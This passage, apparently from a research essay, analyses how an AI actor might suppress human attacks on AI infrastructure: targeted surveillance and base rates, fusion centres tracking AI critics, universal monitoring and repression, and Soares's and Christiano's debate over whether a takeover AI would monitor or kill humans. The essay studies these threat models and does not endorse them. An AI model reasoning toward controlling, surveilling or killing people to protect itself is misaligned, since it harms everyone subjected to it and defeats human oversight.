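| Watches everyone | Software scans all messages and police arrest ten people | A state tracks everyone and decides where each person may go |

A targeted response here means coercing only people whom evidence singles out, however many people the AI actor watched to get that evidence. Scanning a whole country's messages to make ten justified arrests would count as targeted, even though the surveillance would be universal. Anyone who calls such a system targeted should specify that they mean the arrests.

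Surveillance does harm even when no one is arrested. People who expect their messages to be read may stop discussing politics, and thieves or corrupt officials can misuse the data. A government that already watches everyone could also coerce many more people just by changing its rules. Whether universal monitoring is acceptable as a permanent system is part of the dispute over broad population control.

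### From a signal to an arrest

Preemption means stopping a person before they attack, by arresting them, disrupting their plans or denying them the means. It usually starts with collecting signals such as tips, public posts or unusual purchases. Analysts or software then flag the few that deserve attention, and investigators look for facts that confirm or dispel the suspicion. If they confirm it, somebody intervenes, perhaps with a visit, medical treatment or an arrest. Afterwards an independent body should review what happened, correct mistakes and delete the records of people investigators have cleared.

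The system can fail to stop an attacker at any step before the review. Suppose 80 percent of attackers leave a signal that someone collects, analysts flag 70 percent of those attackers, investigators correctly identify 70 percent of those flagged, and 80 percent of interventions come in time. The system then stops only 31 percent of attackers. Perfect flagging would raise that to 45 percent, because the other steps would still fail as often.

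Targeted surveillance worked at every step in the case of Seth Pendley, who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre. Prosecutors said the investigation began when a member of the public told the FBI about alarming posts on a militia forum. Agents traced the account to Pendley. He then described his plan in encrypted messages to an informant, so the FBI didn't need to break the encryption. The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. The FBI didn't need to watch the whole population, but it depended on Pendley being careless and on a stranger taking him seriously.

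Police received an equally good tip about Anthony Warner, the Nashville bomber, but their investigation failed because they did not get inside his home. Better software for spotting suspicious people would not have helped them get in.

Attackers often give warnings like these. In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. They used "lone" more loosely than this account does, including some pairs and some people with links to a group. In almost two-thirds of cases, the attackers had told family or friends that they intended to act, and in about four-fifths, other people knew about the attacker's grievance. Specialists in threat assessment call such disclosures leakage. The researchers found no single profile that fitted the attackers.

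Their study started from known terrorists, so it can't show how many harmless people say similar things. Suppose 300 people in a country of 300 million intend to attack and 64 percent of them tell someone, while one in 10,000 of everyone else says something just as alarming without meaning it. That would produce 192 real warnings and about 30,000 false ones. A system that relied only on tips would also miss at least the 36 percent of attackers who told nobody.

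### The arithmetic of rare attackers

False alarms are a problem for any search of a large population for a rare kind of person. The base rate, the share of the population with the trait being searched for, is one in a million in this example. A test that correctly flags 99 percent of would-be attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else would catch 297 of the 300 would-be attackers, but it would also flag about 300,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be dangerous.

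| Tests applied | Attackers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Attackers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 297 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent | 294 | 300 | 49.5% |
| Three independent | 291 | Fewer than one | 99.9% |
| Two that tend to make the same mistakes | 294 | 60,000 | 0.5% |

A second test of the same quality greatly reduces the number of innocent suspects if it is independent, meaning that the people the first test wrongly flagged are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. In the last row, the second test wrongly flags 20 percent of the innocent people who failed the first. This modest overlap leaves 200 times as many innocent suspects as two independent tests would.

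The true number of attackers may also be far below 300. If only a dozen Americans a year attack AI companies or their supporters, the people flagged by both of two independent tests would still be about 300 innocent people and only 12 attackers.

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) made the best-known case against finding terrorists this way. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They accept that predictive data mining, which uses patterns in large collections of data to predict behaviour, works for some purposes. Banks can learn to recognise credit card fraud from thousands of known examples a year. A shop that sends an advertisement to the wrong person loses perhaps a dollar, so it can tolerate being wrong more than 90 percent of the time.

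One objection to trying to identify terrorists in advance is that there are too few attacks to learn from, and each differs from the last. Looking for unusual behavior instead would pick out many harmless people and could miss a terrorist who tries to act normally. Another objection is that terrorists are so rare that even a test that was 99 percent accurate would wrongly flag about three million Americans, and investigating them all would take officers away from real leads.

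Jonas and Harper give an example from the days after 11 September 2001, when the owner of a data company searched his records for people who might have ties to terrorists, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. He found 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers who had died in the attacks. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 percent of the names were wrong, even though the owner already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

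The example is less one-sided than they suggest. Five hijackers in a list of 1,200 people is about 65,000 times the share of hijackers in the whole population, so such a list could have been a useful place to start if he had made it before the attacks. But it left out 14 of the 19 hijackers, cast suspicion on people partly because they were Muslim, and relied on hindsight.

Jonas and Harper prefer to start from a known suspect and follow the links to other people. The CIA knew by March 2000 that one future 9/11 hijacker had flown to Los Angeles. In August 2001 the FBI assigned the search for another to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open the case. The hijackers shared flats, phone numbers and a credit card, so finding one could have led to others.

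This advice is less helpful against a lone saboteur, who has no accomplices to find. If investigators receive a tip, they can still follow it to a purchase or a rented garage. Taipale (2007), replying to Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, argued that counterterrorism needs predictive tools. He thought technology and policy could be designed together to protect both privacy and security, for instance with audit records that nobody can secretly alter.

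Audits matter because officials may not know whether their programmes work. Harper (2007) told the Senate that secrecy made it hard to tell which security programmes used data mining, let alone whether it was effective.

### Cheap AI investigation

AI could weaken the objection about cost. If a human investigator needed 40 hours to clear each of the 300,000 false alarms, the job would occupy about 6,700 full-time staff for a year. If an AI system could do the same work for $20 a case, the total would be $6 million. The AI could also clear most people using records it already had, so the police would not need to question them or their employers.

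The objection about missing patterns is also weaker than it was in 2006, because a language model does not need thousands of past bombings to distinguish an angry joke from a message that gives a date, a target and a list of materials to buy. It can also combine scattered facts. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said that AI tools can use government data to produce "incredibly detailed inferences about people".

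Truly independent tests are hard to get. Two AI systems that read the same posts will often make the same mistake about a thriller writer, a security researcher or a teenager trying to shock people. Models from different companies may share those mistakes because they were trained on much the same text. A second test adds more if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether the person has bought anything needed for the attack. Even then, both tests could wrongly flag a farmer who posts angrily about a planned data centre and buys fertiliser for crops.

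Nobody could be confident in the 99 percent figure either. An AI actor could estimate how often a test wrongly flags innocent people by running it on volunteers, but it would need attackers to measure how often the test catches them. If a test correctly picked out all nine attacks and plots from 2020 to 2026, its true success rate could still be as low as 72 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The test's designers would also already know about those cases, and future attackers would learn what to avoid.

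Someone also has to tell the system what to look for. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* describes a plan to use software to search for "extremist" rhetoric, and the doubts the plan raised about how officials would define the term. If the definition is vague, even an accurate model could flag millions of people, because that many could fit it.

### Denying the means

An AI actor can avoid some of these problems by controlling access to dangerous materials instead of predicting which people are violent. European Union law, for example, bars the public from buying certain chemicals used to make explosives, except under licence in some countries, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare the requested sequences with those of known pathogens. These checks don't require anyone to examine a customer's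 political opinions.

Similarly, AI companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests from everyone, or reserve its most hazardous abilities for people whose identity and work they have checked. For example, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a group of testers.

Such controls reduce N, the number of people with the means to attack, in the earlier formula for expected attacks, λ = Npq. If the controls deny the means to nine-tenths of the people who would otherwise have them, and would-be attackers are no better than others at evading the controls, expected attacks fall by nine-tenths without anyone identifying an attacker.

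The controls can also help with the base-rate problem. Suppose that each year 100 of the 300 would-be attackers try to buy a restricted material without a licence, and so do 3,000 innocent people who misunderstood the rules. One in 31 of these people is dangerous, compared with one in a million in the general population. The same test, with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, would flag 99 attackers and only about three innocent people. Jonas and Harper allow for such cases, objecting to data mining only when investigators cannot first narrow the data to a group known to contain many real suspects.

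A licensing rule restricts everyone, so it is technically a mild form of broad population control. It is much lighter than a curfew or a travel ban because most people never want a restricted chemical or help with hacking, and those who do can usually apply for permission. The burden grows as more things are restricted.

Some means are impossible to restrict in this way. The alleged attacker at Shannon Airport used an axe, and an arsonist needs only matches and fuel. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies. Insiders such as Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, already have permission to handle dangerous material. Watching the few thousand people with such access would be a much smaller task than watching a country, though.

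AI companies may also need to monitor every user to keep a few from getting the means to carry out an attack. Software that checks requests for signs of weapons work also checks those from students and novelists. Refusing an innocent user's request does them little harm, but reporting them to the police could do a great deal.

### How many misses are too many

An AI actor can afford to miss most people who physically attack AI infrastructure. If 12 people a year tried and the system stopped only 31 percent of them, about eight would go ahead. Even if each caused $60 million of damage, as one man allegedly did at Shannon, the total would be about $500 million a year. That is less than 2 percent of what the first gigawatt of the planned UAE campus will cost, and the whole industry would share the loss. The sixth premise therefore looks false for fires and broken equipment, at least if such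 attacks stay as rare as they are now.

Even much better policing would be inadequate against engineered pandemics. If ten people a year tried to release a dangerous pathogen and police had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would get through would be about 10 percent in a year and 63 percent in a decade. Many of those who got through would still fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Even so, the premise is strongest for a skilled person who works quietly with biological materials. In that case, controls on the materials matter more than guesses about motive. Cyberattacks fall in between, because the damage depends on how many sites run the same software.

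Fear of such a disaster can also change what counts as enough evidence. If acting against an attacker always prevents the attack, someone who considers only expected costs should act against a person whenever the chance that they are an attacker exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of acting against an innocent person and L is the harm from an attack. If L is $10 million, a police visit that costs $1,000 is worthwhile when the chance is above one in 10,000, and a prison term that costs an innocent person $1 million is worthwhile when the chance is above one in ten. A person flagged by one test, with about a one in a thousand chance of being an attacker, would therefore be visited by the police but not imprisoned.

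If L is instead a $10 trillion pandemic, the threshold for prison falls to one in ten million. Everyone in the example has an average one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, so the same rule would imprison the whole population. Far fewer than one in a million people could cause a pandemic, but the example shows that a targeted system needs a rule about evidence that holds even when the feared harm is enormous. Courts require specific facts about a person, which Jonas and Harper call a predicate, before allowing a search or an arrest.

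### How US agencies monitored critics of AI

Since late 2025, American police and intelligence analysts have been looking for people who might attack AI infrastructure. Much of this work has taken place in fusion centres, which were set up after the September 2001 attacks to share intelligence among federal, state and local agencies.

On 4 December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent other agencies a bulletin about data centres. The Intercept published the bulletin on 1 June 2026 in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The analysts judged that "domestic violent extremists", from white supremacists to anarchists, were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which could not independently verify the document, reported in *Philly police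 said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* that the analysts had "medium confidence" that centres in the region could face physical or cyber threats.

The analysts also acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centres in the area. They relied on news reports, a journal article, federal reports based on public sources, and social media posts. One anonymous user wanted to "burn down" data centres, and a blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The analysts also cited a Facebook meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage AI infrastructure. According to the bulletin, commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon site in Pennsylvania as a "potential target", though The Intercept found versions of the same meme unconnected to any particular site.

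Some of these posts deserved a closer look, since Pendley's case also began with forum posts. The analysts' list of warning signs is much harder to defend. Alongside small acts of vandalism, it included "more disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts and protests, and extensive criticism of higher electricity bills. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly.

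Lawful opposition to data centres is almost useless for finding attackers, because so many people share it. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) reports that communities across the United States passed 40 moratoriums on data centres on election day in November 2026. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having data centres as neighbours. Even if every attacker shared that opposition, learning that a person opposed a local data centre would raise the chance that they were an attacker only from one in a million to about 1.4 in a million.

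A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, replied that the centre respects lawful protest and that such assessments provide "situational awareness" without treating protected speech as criminal. The Philadelphia civil rights lawyer Paul Hetznecker called the bulletin an attempt to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all". Although police can read public posts without accusing anyone of a crime, the analysts had presented protest itself as a sign of danger, and colleagues who received the bulletin might treat protesters as dangerous.

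The Philadelphia bulletin was part of a wider pattern. On 26 May 2026 (OECD, *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI*, 2026), WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* summarises WIRED's findings. WIRED noted that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" did not appear in any of the DHS's or FBI's public reports on domestic extremism, so the category seems to be new.

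Analysts in New York warned that a "chaotic atmosphere" caused by AI over the next five years could lead to large protests, civil unrest and violence. A fusion centre in Western Pennsylvania suggested that foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists might target data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Several centres were also tracking town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres.

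The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who "commit or intend to commit violence" and crimes that break federal law or threaten national security. That standard is reasonable, but it does not explain why fusion centres took an interest in budget meetings. The Department of Homeland Security did not immediately respond. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, called the suspicious activity reports that such agencies collect "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe vague or innocent behaviour.

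Officials can point to real violence. According to Gizmodo, the New York analysts cited the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly leads a group with radical beliefs about AI and suspected links to several killings. The shooting at Councillor Gibson's home and the alleged firebombing of Sam Altman's home followed in April 2026. The FBI later said it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with drones carrying explosives. Abrams notes that, according to one affidavit, a suspect had been in contact with a group whose grievances included data centres' water use. Local officials have also faced threats, which Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

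The Philadelphia analysts were therefore right to expect that someone would turn to violence over AI. A general forecast like theirs might persuade a councillor to buy a security camera, but it would not have helped anyone distinguish the Indianapolis gunman from the other people who opposed the same project. Abrams recommends that police focus narrowly on signs of violent intent while politicians respond to the public's complaints.

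### How targeted programmes widen

Analysts face pressure to look beyond violent people partly because attacks are rare. An analyst whose job is to warn about extremists will seldom have a real plot to report, but can always find angry posts. Missing an attacker could also end the analyst's career, while an unnecessary warning about a protest group usually has no consequences for the analyst.

Politicians can add to that pressure. In September 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to treat antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a terrorist organisation. Three days later he issued NSPM-7, a broader directive on political violence. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that about a month after the antifa order, a Florida fusion centre described the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal group, as antifa's "legal representative" and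 warned that inflatable animal costumes at protests were propaganda. The White House said the directive concerns people engaged in organised political violence. In June 2026 Republican lawmakers asked the FBI to investigate whether opposition to data centres was a Chinese influence campaign. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republicans led 55 percent of that opposition.

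Similar abuses occurred before the current backlash against AI. In 2010 the governor of Pennsylvania apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups including opponents of fracking. Fusion centres have also issued warnings about Black Lives Matter and oil pipeline protesters.

Corporate intelligence firms now also sell reports on opposition to data centres, according to Boguslaw (2026), in *Private Intelligence Firms Selling Dossiers on AI Data Center Critics*. Jackson and Totoni (2026), in *Big Tech’s PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*, quote a job advertisement from Data Center Watch, which counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The job involves researching "political risks" using sources that include social media. The same person may end up reporting on threats to a project's planning permission and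 threats to the building, although the two are quite different.

AI companies are less consistent on surveillance than their critics or their own statements might suggest. Anthropic sought limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, and the dispute that followed led Trump to order federal agencies to stop using its products. Yet an advertisement for a security job at Anthropic, quoted by The American Prospect, lists "activism" among the global threats to track, next to terrorism and crime. An employee could easily take this to mean that the company treats lawful critics as attackers, though the wording does not show that it does.

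Designating AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams and hospitals already have, could widen the monitoring further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to do this. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. ARI (2026) gives technical reasons for it, such as tampering with training data and the number of sectors that depend on a few companies' models. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that the designation would also let companies and federal police exchange more information about citizens. His unnamed sources predict that its main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics.

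This evidence shows how a search for violent people can spread to lawful critics, but not how often that happens, since journalists are more likely to obtain and publish the worst documents. Because it all concerns human agencies and companies, it is also a weak guide to how an AI system acting for itself would behave. Such a system would have no career to protect or president to please, and it might apply a strict rule about evidence more consistently than any police force. But it would have little reason to adopt a strict rule if false alarms had no consequences for it, and it could watch a few million more people with almost no extra effort.

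## Broad population control

An AI actor whose targeted responses missed too many attackers might restrict everyone instead. According to the seventh premise, such restrictions would work and would do less harm than they prevent. Whether they would work depends on what the actor restricts and how people react.

### Five forms of control

| Form | What it would prevent | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
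| Universal monitoring with the power to intervene | Attacks that take visible preparation | Sensors around everyone, software or staff to interpret the data, and police who arrive in time |
| Limits on technology | Attacks that need special tools, such as laboratory equipment or a strong hacking model | Control over every maker, every seller and every existing copy |
| Limits on movement | Physical attacks away from home | Passes, checkpoints and constant enforcement |
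| Separation from infrastructure | Physical attacks and most insider attacks | Machines that run and repair everything without people, on guarded land |
| Killing | All human attacks, if nobody survives | No further need for human labour, and a way to reach everyone before survivors can retaliate |

These forms of control are ordered roughly from mild to severe, though the severity of each depends on how strictly it is applied. For example, being constantly recorded could be worse than losing access to a few chemicals.

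Monitoring works best against someone who spends months in a laboratory. It works much less well against someone with an axe, who may do nothing suspicious until a few minutes before the attack. Limits on movement keep people away from data centres but don't stop a hacker working from home. Separation doesn't stop a pathogen from killing people whom an AI system might need or value.

Killing everyone would leave no such gaps, but killing only part of the population could achieve very little. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants to attack AI systems. Killing 99 percent of humanity would leave 80 million survivors, and if one in 10,000 of them wanted revenge, there would still be 8,000 would-be attackers.

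Milder forms of control could have the same problem. The expected number of successful attacks is λ = Npq, where N is the number of people with the means to attack, p is the share of them who try, and q is the share of attempts that succeed. Limits on technology reduce N, and monitoring and separation reduce q, but any of these measures might raise p. If monitoring cut q by nine-tenths and resentment of it raised p tenfold, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same.

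### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

The best-known case for universal monitoring is in Bostrom (2019), the paper with the "easy nukes" thought experiment. Bostrom first argues that secrecy, restrictions on materials and deterrence are not general solutions, since none of them would be enough in that scenario.

Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would also help surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a new weapon would require. It could be one, a hundred or a hundred thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the possibilities span five orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people lowers that number by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That is 6 percent of the range, so it prevents the disaster in about 6 percent of cases.

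That leaves what he calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. He illustrates an intense version with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious scenes to human "freedom officers", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

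Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 percent of world economic output. That is roughly $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks it could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But if each person set off one alert a month and an officer spent ten minutes on each alert, the world would need almost nine million full-time officers.

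Bostrom also argues that waiting for clear evidence of danger could be a mistake, because a reliable system would take many years to build and the warning before a disaster might be hours or days. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. A government that lacked one when the danger appeared might resort to locking up anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city, which could mean about a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would support this after losing a few cities.

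Bostrom calls his argument "pro tanto", meaning that it counts in favour of surveillance but other considerations may outweigh it, and he declines to judge whether they do. The argument's strength depends on how likely a sufficiently dangerous technology is to appear. A reader objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the paper, made Bostrom sound like an advocate, and its author admitted that some of the wording was sloppy. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

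*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is probably true, but it is reassuring only if one such person is not enough to cause one. Bostrom's argument for this kind of surveillance barely applies to attacks on data centres, which society can survive without it. His threshold is the devastation of civilisation, and a fire that destroys a hall of chips falls far short of that.

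### Abuse, error and permanence

Bostrom lists many of the dangers himself. A despot could use the system to prevent a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone else. The system would also lead to self-censorship and false alarms, as any surveillance of a whole population can.

The worst danger is that the tyranny might never end. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that a tyrant would seize the system and use it to defeat all opposition, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63 percent. Leaving the system on standby would not remove the danger, because a new ruler could switch it on. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such an "architecture of surveillance" would be hard to dismantle.

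Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a given decision. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic. Both points have some force. But the safeguard would work only if the bodies stayed independent, and whoever gained control of the system would know what all their members said in private.

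Perfect enforcement would also make it harder to discover that a law is wrong. People who helped slaves escape from the American South broke the law, and many relied on secrecy. Bostrom raises the related concern that a world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But a camera that can detect someone growing a pathogen can also detect someone hiding a fugitive, so only the restraint of the people in charge would keep surveillance within that limit.

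### How people react to repression

Governments have never run a high-tech panopticon, but they have often punished whole communities for the acts of a few. In a paper that discusses Russia's campaigns in Chechnya, Siroky and Dzutsati note that scholars generally agree that selective violence works better than indiscriminate violence.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas made an influential argument in his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that when soldiers kill people regardless of what they have done, staying out of the rebellion offers no protection, and joining the rebels may be safer. Selective violence gives people a reason to stay out of it, but requires information, usually from local informers. Kalyvas tested his theory on killings in villages in the Argolid region of Greece during the 1940s. Selective killings were most common where one side had firm but incomplete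 control, so that it could protect informers and still had enemies to find.

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) reports that Kalyvas's book also cites at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which collective targeting provoked more rebel violence. Lyall warns that such evidence can mislead because researchers interview people who joined a rebellion after soldiers destroyed their village, but those who stayed home out of fear are much harder to find and count.

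Some extremists count on a harsh reaction. *The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which an extremist faction decides whether to attack a government in the hope of provoking a crackdown. The strategy can fail, but a crackdown can win the faction support from moderates by damaging the economy, which leaves people with less to lose, or by persuading them that the government never cared about their welfare. An AI actor that imposed a curfew on a city after one man burned down a substation would run both risks.

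Lyall found a case in which indiscriminate violence seems to have reduced attacks. He studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. One base fired 71 percent of the strikes, following a doctrine of shelling at random times without any sign of enemy movement. Most of the remaining strikes, from another base, were accidents or the work of drunken soldiers. Lyall compared 73 shelled settlements with 74 unshelled ones, matched for population, terrain and earlier violence. Between the 90 days before each strike and the 90 days after it, insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled settlements relative to the others.

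He suggests two explanations. Heavy shelling can drive away the people who feed and hide the rebels. Lighter shelling can turn villagers against the rebels for drawing fire, so that the villagers petition the rebels to stop or change sides, a brutal version of in-group policing.

The finding depends on the shelling being close to random. A writer at the politics blog Duck of Minerva doubted that it was. If the gunners tended to pick places where attacks had just peaked, attacks there would probably have fallen anyway. Lyall's matching reduces this problem, but only for factors he could measure. Fighters might also have taken revenge later or elsewhere, and he examines both possibilities in the paper.

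Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that moderate repression creates more rebels than it removes, while extreme repression removes them faster than they can recruit. This could reconcile the conflicting results. His main data cover 14 Chechen districts over 144 months and include about 35,000 incidents of government violence, from arrests to air strikes, and 9,500 of rebel violence. If the government conducts no operations in an average district, his model predicts fewer than one rebel attack the next month. It predicts 18 after 100 operations and fewer than one after 250.

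The same rise and fall appeared in 60 to 96 percent of the 71 countries Zhukov examined, depending on the dataset and method. The estimates are least certain at the highest levels of government violence, which are rare; the average Chechen district had 17 operations a month. Governments also choose when to use violence, so other factors may explain part of the pattern, and Zhukov can adjust only for those he has measured.

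A government that wins by such means may have to keep using them indefinitely. Zhukov points out that Chechnya rebelled again in the 1990s despite two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress it, including mass deportation.

Much of this may not apply to lone saboteurs. Repression in Chechnya could defeat the rebels by cutting them off from villagers who supplied food, shelter and recruits. Somebody who works alone doesn't need this support, so frightening the neighbours would achieve much less. Repression would still provoke a backlash, because it can give people a grievance even when there is no organisation to recruit them. It therefore looks less effective for an AI actor facing lone attackers than it was for Russia, and about as likely to provoke a backlash.

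### Surveillance and the people who run it

Better information may let a government coerce fewer people. Zhukov found that governments with many secret police agencies had to raise violence about 5.7 standard deviations above its average before rebels gave way, compared with 11.5 for other governments. He presents this as a correlation, not as proof that the agencies caused the difference.

In 2021 the political scientist Xu Xu published *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, a study of digital surveillance in China. Chinese counties introduced surveillance systems at different times, so he could compare how each county changed with how others changed over the same years. After surveillance arrived, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that dictators who cannot tell who their real opponents are have to keep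 everyone fairly content, and that surveillance lets them arrest those opponents and spend less on everyone else.

This suggests that universal monitoring would often lead to more targeted coercion, because an actor that knows enough about each person has little need for a curfew. But ordinary citizens were also worse off, even though the people arrested were activists. By the same logic, an AI system with excellent surveillance would have less reason to offer humans a generous settlement. It might restrict each person only lightly while leaving humans a shrinking share of the world.

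Surveillance also creates a danger for the ruler who orders it, because the secret police learn the ruler's weaknesses as well as the opposition's. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski modelled the relationship between a ruler and the security agency that keeps opponents from organising. An agency strong enough to protect the ruler can also demand political influence at the ruler's expense, or enrich itself through corruption. In their theoretical model, both the ruler and the agency do better, and the ruler is more likely to survive, if the agency can seek political influence but has no opportunity for corruption.

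### If AI systems do the watching

Several of these limits would weaken or disappear if AI systems watched people and enforced the rules. The nine million freedom officers would be unnecessary, and software does not take bribes to feed a family. Soldiers have sometimes brought down a government by refusing to fire on protesters, but machines built to obey might fire, and they would have no relatives in the crowd. Collecting information would also become cheaper, so the AI actor would depend less on informers.

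A president whose police were machines would need the consent of far fewer people, but would still need that of the engineers and companies who maintained them. Dragu and Przeworski's problem would then arise with these people instead, because anyone who could change the software could turn the machines against the president.

Human rulers need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which discourages them from ruining the whole population. An AI system acting for itself might not need human labour. If it were self-sufficient, it could keep restrictions in place for centuries with little harm to itself. It would also not die of old age, and a dictator's death has often been a chance for change.

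Other limits would remain. Attackers would still be rare and would still learn what to avoid, and a drone would need time to reach a fire. Saboteurs could also attack the monitoring network, and if every camera ran the same software, one way of deceiving it would work everywhere. An AI system that delegated policing to other AI systems would have to be sure they shared its goals. Rival AI systems might object to one system controlling every human being, or might hide useful humans from it.

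### Whether an AI system would monitor people or kill them

AI systems powerful enough to run such a network might be able to kill everyone instead. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a superintelligent AI system wholly indifferent to humans would do so. He gives two reasons and considers either one sufficient.

One argument is that such an AI system would want the energy and material that people and other living things depend on. Abundant energy elsewhere would not save them, because the system could take that too. If it left Earth alone but enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, Earth would freeze.

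His other reason is that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat. In a footnote, he says that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring all of them closely enough to prevent this despite their attempts to subvert the monitoring.

Soares accepts that an AI system that cared about people would spare them, just as some people keep horses that no longer do useful work. But he thinks making an AI system care even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He also allows for stranger outcomes, such as an AI system that stores human minds and sells them to aliens, and says he is not highly confident about which would occur.

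The security argument is about people who build a rival AI system, because a lone saboteur who burns down a substation poses little threat to a superintelligence. If the danger is a rival AI, limits on technology might also be enough. One commenter on the post suggested that destroying human technology would be easier than killing everyone, since eight billion "cavemen" could not soon produce a superintelligence. The commenter conceded that most people would die anyway without global supply chains. A ban on advanced chips would be far less destructive, and inspecting the few factories able to make them would be much easier than watching everyone. The ban would fail if people learned to build dangerous AI with ordinary computers.

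Another commenter challenged the claim that monitoring is hard, arguing that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies. A body uses roughly 100 watts. If monitoring each person took the same amount, eight billion people would require 800 gigawatts, about a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. That would be a heavy burden for an AI system that had only recently come to power, but trivial for one that could collect a large part of the sunlight reaching Earth, since 800 gigawatts is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the total.

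A related objection is that weak humans would not be worth killing. A superintelligence would be far better than humans at building its own successors, so it should worry more about whether those successors will share its goals than about humans, who could hardly compete without powerful AI allies. One reply was that an AI system can have more than one problem at a time. This is true, but it does not show that humans would be a large enough problem to justify extermination. The person who raised the objection accepted that the security argument could apply during the transition to superintelligence, before the AI side was dominant.

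Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that he thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of involving billions of deaths, not 99 percent. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion.

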